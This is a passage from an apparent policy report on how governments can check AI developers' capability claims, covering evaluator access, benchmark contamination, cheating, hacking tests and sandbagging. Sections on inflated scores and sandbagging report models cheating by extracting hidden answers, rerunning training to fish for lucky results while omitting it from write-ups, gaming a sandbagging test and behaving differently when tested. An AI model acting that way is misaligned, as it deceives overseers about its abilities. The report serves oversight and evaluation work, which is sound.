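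An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models the same month. Developers who saw this may find it hard to refuse the government access. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Thirty days is enough for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2, so officials can't rely on this access period to check a request for special treatment.

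The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. Hiring an auditor also doesn't by itself give any government the auditor's findings.

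The European Union can demand more. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main limit is that the Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. An official can't use that power just to find out whether a developer deserves a subsidy. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

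American state laws mostly compel developers to produce documents and reports:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it more useful against understatement than against exaggeration.
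- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, which is a different question from whether its model can do what it says.

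Agencies with investigative powers can also issue subpoenas. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can force a developer to hand over internal emails it would be unlikely to volunteer, and an executive who lies under oath risks prosecution. But the subpoena has to serve an investigation within the agency's remit, the developer can contest it in court, and documents alone don't show how a model performs on a new test.

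Officials can make access to models, records and staff a condition of special treatment, but this works only on developers that want it. A developer that has understated a dangerous ability in order to avoid regulation isn't asking for special treatment, so governments need legal powers to demand evidence from it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

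The two companies' arrangements differ most in scope. METR assesses Anthropic's risks broadly, and on 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, which is the kind of claim a government may have to judge. OpenAI's assessors have narrower projects on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and intends to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing tests of alignment. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI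 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. None of these projects measures how capable the models are, so an official who wants to check OpenAI's claims about automated research will need a separate agreement.

OpenAI's assessors also have less freedom inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR reported that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely, and Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These limits may matter little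 for a narrow review of alignment tests, but an evaluator checking a claim about research speed needs to be able to find any engineers who disagree with it.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This in effect gives OpenAI a veto over the public evidence on unreleased models, and developers often make their boldest claims about such models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government that wants them would have to ask for them in its own agreement.

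Anthropic's terms on redaction are no more generous. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

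*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit the flaw before engineers fix it. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a developer exaggerated a capability, because learning that a model is weaker than claimed puts nobody at risk. A government that needs the findings to make a decision should set its own deadline for receiving them, even if the public has to wait longer.

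### Why developers resist, and what officials can answer

Developers worry that evaluators will be easier to hack than the developers themselves. The evaluator METR reported two security incidents in *Update on Security at METR* (2026). In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

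The incidents are a good reason not to send sensitive material to an evaluator's own computers, but a much weaker reason to refuse access altogether. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work, because the evaluator uses the developer's devices and the material never leaves the building. Banks already host inspectors this way. Evaluators may also be able to use secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where a program can test a model without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

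Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who overhears how a developer trains its models cannot forget it. Developers can limit evaluators' access to what the claim requires, seat them away from unrelated projects and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that under strict enough terms evaluators may pose less risk than employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. Developers seem able to accept the remaining risk. In early 2026 four direct competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers kept control over which non-public information METR could disclose.

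These protections can go too far. If the developer reads all of an evaluator's notes before they leave the building, it can learn what the evaluator suspects and prepare an answer. An agency can avoid this by having its own security officer screen the notes.

Engineers also have to spend time setting up accounts, explaining systems and answering questions. A standard contract and a single contact person at the developer reduce this work. If ten employees each spent 20 hours on a review, and each hour cost the company $300, the total would be $60,000. That expense might annoy a developer that has volunteered for a routine check, but it is a weak objection from one that is asking for hundreds of millions of dollars.

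Developers worry more about the legal risk that a court may order someone to hand over the evaluators' findings. A US court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Officials can promise to notify the developer of any such demand and support its request for confidential treatment, but they shouldn't promise that a damaging finding will stay secret.

### A minimum access list

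Apollo Research proposes to design embedded evaluations around verifying or falsifying a developer's specific claims, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Governments can use the same idea to keep their requests short, by leaving out anything that could not change their view of the claim. For most requests for special treatment, the evaluator will need at least:

- The exact model version that the claim concerns, with the developer's own tools and settings, for at least two months, and enough computing to repeat the main tests.
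- A version without safeguards if the claim involves a dangerous ability, or if the developer could gain by understating one. In those cases the evaluator also needs permission to train the model further on the developer's premises.
- Full transcripts, including the model's reasoning, of every test that the application cites.
- A list of all the relevant tests that the developer has run on the model, including failures, and the right to rerun a sample that the evaluator picks.
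- Computing and spending records for the results in the application. If the claim concerns research speed, these should cover at least the previous 18 months so that the evaluator can compare growth in computing with progress.
- A random sample of internal usage logs, which the evaluator draws from the complete set.
- Private interviews with at least ten employees of the evaluator's choice, without managers or company lawyers in the room. The developer has to release these employees from their confidentiality agreements for the purpose and promise not to punish them.
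- An unredacted report for the agency, which the developer can correct on points of fact within two weeks but cannot block.
- Prompt notice of any change to the model, its tools or its safeguards during the review.

A developer may have a good reason to refuse a request, and the evaluator can sometimes get the same evidence another way, such as by reading logs on site instead of receiving copies. If the developer refuses without an adequate reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case. Officials should tell the developer about this rule before the review begins and record each refusal next to the part of the claim that it leaves unproved.

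## Testing whether a capability has been exaggerated

A developer can grant all of this access and still rely on a score that makes its model look better than it is. The score is accurate but misleading if the model saw the answers during training, or if the developer ran the test thirty times and published only the best result.

### How scores become inflated

Test questions easily get into training data because developers collect much of that data from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote new problems as hard as those in a popular public benchmark and gave both sets to the same models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower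 on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the original test but 39 per cent on a version from June to August 2026. The model may have read about the older flaws during training, but the newer ones may also be harder. An evaluator could check this by timing security specialists on a few flaws of each kind. If the newer flaws take them no longer, memory is the likelier explanation. In either case, officials who worry about attacks on newly discovered flaws should rely on the 39 per cent figure.

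Sometimes the developer has seen a test that the public has not. In late 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed only around the time of that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. In April Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent.

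Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The lower score in April has other possible explanations, since the released model was a different version, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But a developer can benefit from access to the problems without training on the answers, for instance by building ten versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the test.

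Evaluators can check whether a model has memorised answers by keeping some problems back from its developer. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the problems its developer has seen, but only 5 of 50 equally hard problems the developer has not seen. The chance of a score that low through bad luck alone is less than one in a hundred. Unsolved problems are an even better check, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. Those solutions are much harder to explain by memorisation than the FrontierMath score is.

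Developers can also enter a test many times and publish only their best result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers had privately tested many versions and published only the scores they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, whose scores differed by 17 points. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 identical entries will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed several findings and replied that any developer could test privately.

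Meta advertised second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, for an unreleased Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site added it. An evaluator can detect both a substituted model and a lucky score by testing the exact version in the application on new tasks, where a lucky score will probably fall.

### Hidden costs and hidden help

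A developer can raise a model's score by spending more on computing. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated $20 a puzzle. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent. François Chollet, who created the test, reported at the time that OpenAI had asked that the cost of the higher score not be published. Multiplying the two published figures gives about $3,400 a puzzle, while Chollet thought a person would solve one for about $5. The higher score was a real scientific result, but it would have been weak evidence that o3 could replace people at that kind of work.

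Counting rules can also hide the cost. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the rules for a large set of hacking tests. Most count a single attempt, but OpenAI's simulated networks count as solved if any of 16 attempts works. On another test in noze's table, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. If every attempt had an independent 88 per cent chance, four attempts would have solved 99.98 per cent, so the model must have kept failing on the same few tasks. Officials need the result of every run because they can't work out one figure from the other.

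Human help can inflate a result even more. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were doing it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. An evaluator would catch this by running the system on machines that the developer's staff cannot access.

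With a scientific or security discovery, human help is more likely to be a hint or a choice of where to look. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who found it unclear what role people had played in finding the software flaws. The developer can answer that objection with full transcripts. If it has none, the evaluator can give the model similar software and a one-line instruction, and see whether it still finds flaws.

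Sometimes a model inflates its score by cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated such cases. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20, its score is 80 per cent when cheating counts as success, 75 per cent when the evaluator drops those tasks, and 60 per cent when cheating counts as failure. An official who asks what the model can do unsupervised should use the 60 per cent figure. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and to OpenAI's credit they let it report the cheating.

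### Why staff surveys overstate speed

When a developer claims that AI has accelerated its research, it may cite its own employees' estimates of the speed-up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) provides the best-known reason to doubt such estimates. In this trial, sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

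That slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better at programming. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but the result was hard to interpret because many programmers were by then unwilling to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much programmers thought AI changed their speed and how much it actually did is still relevant, because better models don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed.

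METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked about the value of the work, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data display in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She has worked ten times as fast, but if the display is only worth an hour of her time, she has gained nothing. A developer that reports speed can therefore exaggerate its progress even if every employee answers accurately.

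METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had reported a gain in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. AI developers' surveys have often been smaller. METR notes that Anthropic relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people for its reports on two earlier models, and on a poll of 130 people in a workplace chat for its report on Mythos.

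Officials can still use a survey as a rough upper limit on the gain. If employees tend to overestimate their gains, and a developer's own staff report a doubling, a claim that research goes ten times as fast is very doubtful. To establish a gain, the developer needs a comparison, such as having staff work without AI for a month on randomly selected projects. METR suggests asking managers about the value of their teams' work, which would be cheaper but would still rely on opinion.

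### A hacking claim that survived an outside test

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, have reached the "Critical" level of its own scale for hacking ability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. According to SecurityWeek, the rating meant OpenAI had to add safeguards before it could release GPT-6 Astra. The claim therefore made more work for OpenAI, though it also advertised the model's strength.

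In November, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a claim of the second kind. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

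| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating for both models.

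The test avoids most of the problems above. OpenAI did not design the network, AISI published the number of runs and their cost, and the older model served as a control. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in all twelve runs, which would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78 per cent. But all twelve runs used the same network, so the result is a much less precise guide to the model's success rate on other companies' networks.

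AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, so if it had the same advantage, the mistake can't have made the network easy. But the mistake may still have made a hard task feasible for the newer models. A few runs on a corrected copy would show whether it did and, at these prices, would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

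Nobody was defending the network either, whereas security staff at a real company may notice an intruder and shut it out. AISI has written that its simulated networks also lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A model that takes 15 hours and triggers fifty alarms would do as well in such a test as one that went undetected. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do with the models.

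The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. The labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. But GPT-6 Astra's failure to solve any Elite challenges is a reason to doubt that it meets the first part of OpenAI's definition, which covers flaws of every severity in many hardened systems. The model needs to meet only one part, and AISI's evidence for the other is strong, except that its tests had no active defenders.

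Officials could therefore accept the claim as a reason to strengthen government networks straight away. But if OpenAI wanted public money to build a hacking tool for the military, officials should first ask for a test against active defenders.

### A claim about Mythos that was half right

Anthropic's April claim about Mythos Preview covered two abilities, finding software flaws and exploiting known ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each.

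One analysis combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had thought the two models equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several tests. The difference was clear on harder tests and with the version that Anthropic's partners received. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports AISI's own tests of the model, likewise found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

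A rise in the number of flaws found may partly reflect a harder search. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 average by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had given its partners free credits, so they were probably also searching much harder. The May count was about 3.6 times the 2025 average, so if the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on the search, they found no more flaws per dollar than before.

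Older models were already good at finding software flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, which is heavily audited and which its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

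That advantage could still save a lot of work. If one model sends 20 reports and another sends 50, and each set contains 10 real flaws, a maintainer who spends three hours on each report needs 60 hours for the first set and 150 for the second. An agency could measure the difference by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same software and the same budget, then counting the confirmed flaws and the hours people spent checking the reports.

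The review has limits that a government test could avoid. Epoch AI ran none of these tests for the review. It read some scores off published charts, took others from the developers' own reports and had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. The seven-month figure is therefore good evidence of a large jump but not a precise measurement of its size.

### Two models that could not reinvent a training method

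In October, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could automate AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that each model received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, had no internet access and was asked to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it.

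GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that came from repeating runs, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Fable 5 reached 2 per cent (Owen 2026), which amounts to no useful improvement.

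Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote up their results in a way that made them look better than they were. When they made no progress, the models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Singh and colleagues found the same fault on Chatbot Arena, but here the models themselves were responsible. A developer that lets its models summarise their own experiments could pass on an exaggerated claim without knowing it.

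Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but Owen and Bye attribute most of it to memory, since the model rebuilt part of SDPO and searched the code for it by name. Its write-up did not mention SDPO. Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that models had become much better at inventing methods within weeks. GPT-6 Astra still did not match the original paper, so it also had difficulty turning a known idea into a working method.

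These results count heavily against a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 could replace AI researchers in October 2026. They are weaker evidence about AI research in general, because Epoch AI used only one method, SDPO, as its target. SDPO was also a difficult target because it was a successful, published method, while the many human projects that failed never became benchmarks. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either. Owen and Bye stress how fast models are improving, so an agency should repeat the test on any newer model a developer presents.

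### A protocol for the government's own test

Suppose a developer asks for a $200 million loan guarantee, claiming that its new model can invent training methods as well as human researchers can. An agency could check this claim with an improved version of Epoch AI's test.

1. The agency chooses the tasks after the developer has fixed the version of the model. It could ask university groups for ten methods that they have not yet published, and pay them to delay publication until the test is over. The model should run on machines that the evaluator controls, because a developer that receives the tasks through its own service could train on them before the next test. The evaluator also adds two published methods. If the model does much better on those, it is probably relying on memory.

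2. The agency writes down the rule for success before the first run. For example, the model succeeds on a task if its method achieves at least half the gain of the human one after the same training time. The evaluator, not the model, measures the gain by training with the finished method five times from new random starting points and taking the average, so that a lucky run can't decide the result. Cheating counts as failure.

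3. The evaluator numbers every run in advance and publishes the result of each. With three runs per task, there will be 30 results on the unpublished methods. A run that stops for technical reasons stays in the list with an explanation, as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run did. The developer may practise on other tasks beforehand, but it can't replace a bad run with a better one.

4. The evaluator records the full cost, including failed runs and any human help. It also gives the same budget to an older model. If both do equally well, the developer may have shown the value of a larger budget and not of its new model.

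5. Ten researchers who don't work for the developer each attempt one of the unpublished methods with the same instructions and computing. The test then compares the model with what people achieve when they try, not only with their published successes. The choice of people matters a lot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work from its office.

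6. A second team reruns two of the tasks from the first team's records, and builds two more tasks from scratch. The reruns can expose false or selective reporting. The new tasks are there to catch mistakes in the setup, because a team that copied Zero Energy exactly would have copied AISI's error too.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, each run would cost $7,500. Thirty runs would cost $225,000, and the ten researchers would need another $75,000 of computing. If three months of work cost $50,000 per researcher, the main comparison would come to $800,000, or 0.4 per cent of the guarantee. The older model, the published methods and the second team would add to this, but the whole test should still cost well under 1 per cent of the guarantee.

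Ten tasks are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds on nearly all of them from one that succeeds on hardly any. A close result would require more tasks or a weaker guarantee. A low score may also mean that the evaluator failed to get the model's best performance, so the developer should be able to approve the instructions and tools, but not the tasks, before the test begins.

The agency should have the tasks ready before a developer applies. AISI needed five months to build the network it used to test GPT-6.2 Astra, while twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000. The models solved the network the first time AISI tested them on it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An agency that starts designing a test only when a developer applies may have to decide before the test is ready, or test the developer's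 next model with tasks that are already too easy.

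## Testing whether a capability has been held back

Counting every failed run against the developer works only if the developer wants its model to succeed. A developer that asks for special treatment usually wants this, but it may still want the model to look weak in some respect. When a system performs below its true ability in a test, researchers call this sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own.

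A developer may want to understate some capabilities to stay under a regulatory threshold or hide a lead from rivals, even while it exaggerates others. For example, a developer seeking a loan guarantee will want to show how well its model designs drugs, but would prefer the model to score poorly on hacking tests if a high score would delay its release.

A poor initial result can also make later progress look larger. Suppose a model already completes 50 per cent of a set of research tasks, but the developer reports 30 per cent when it applies for public money. If the model reaches 60 per cent two years later, the programme will seem to have produced 30 points of progress instead of 10. An agency can prevent this by having its own evaluator measure the starting point, with the same tools and budget as the final test.

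### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out, that the developer arranged a weak test, or that the model underperformed of its own accord. A success is easier to interpret because it shows that the model has at least the ability it used.

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the elicitation was stronger. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the evaluator's methods would reveal such an ability 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If they would reveal it only 30 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 41 per cent.

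Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's measured performance, even when it is accidental. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models using basic tools with models using the best tools that outsiders had built for them. In late 2024, the better tools raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40 per cent, so an honest evaluator with basic tools would have badly underestimated that year's models.

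Scoring rules can have an even bigger effect, as METR (2026) found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR estimated how long a task, measured in hours of skilled human work, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the tasks where the model cheated, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure guards against exaggeration, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so 11 hours is not an upper limit on its ability.

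METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable if OpenAI was acting in good faith, but a developer's own scores are poor protection if it wants its model to look weak.

A developer can even hide an ability without meaning to. It may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only train the model not to show it. The developer would then honestly report that the knowledge was gone, although a little further training could bring it back.

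### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known product that behaved differently under test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work, hoping to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had met it in a California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too.

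The Volkswagens contained a "defeat device", software that recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during that test. The researchers detected its effect without finding the software. They measured the same gases in ordinary driving, with equipment that Volkswagen did not control, and found much higher emissions than in the laboratory.

However, the gap did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical faults, and in December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models until it explained the gap. The US Environmental Protection Agency then put the emissions at up to 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

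An agency can likewise withhold special treatment from an AI developer until the developer explains any gap between its model's results in testing and in everyday use. This gap is harder to measure than it is for cars, because a car emits the same gases on the road as in the laboratory, while a model's everyday tasks may be much easier or harder than the test. Evaluators therefore have to compare the model's results on test tasks and everyday tasks that are similar.

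### Models that recognise a test

Much of the research on sandbagging builds on *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. They instructed leading models of the time, including GPT-4, to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while maintaining their general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises the work as showing that a model, or the people who control it, could produce almost any score they liked.

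Those models were following instructions, but the UK AI Security Institute also looked for models that sandbagged without being told to. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is fairly good evidence about the models of 2025, but the monitor could catch only what the models wrote down.

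GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, has focused more on what its testers want. The news site Forkast reports that it tried to game one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests but was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of the samples. Evaluators can't count on later models being wrong so often.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two of Anthropic's models. When AISI asked them afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who searched the transcripts only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game'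 safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

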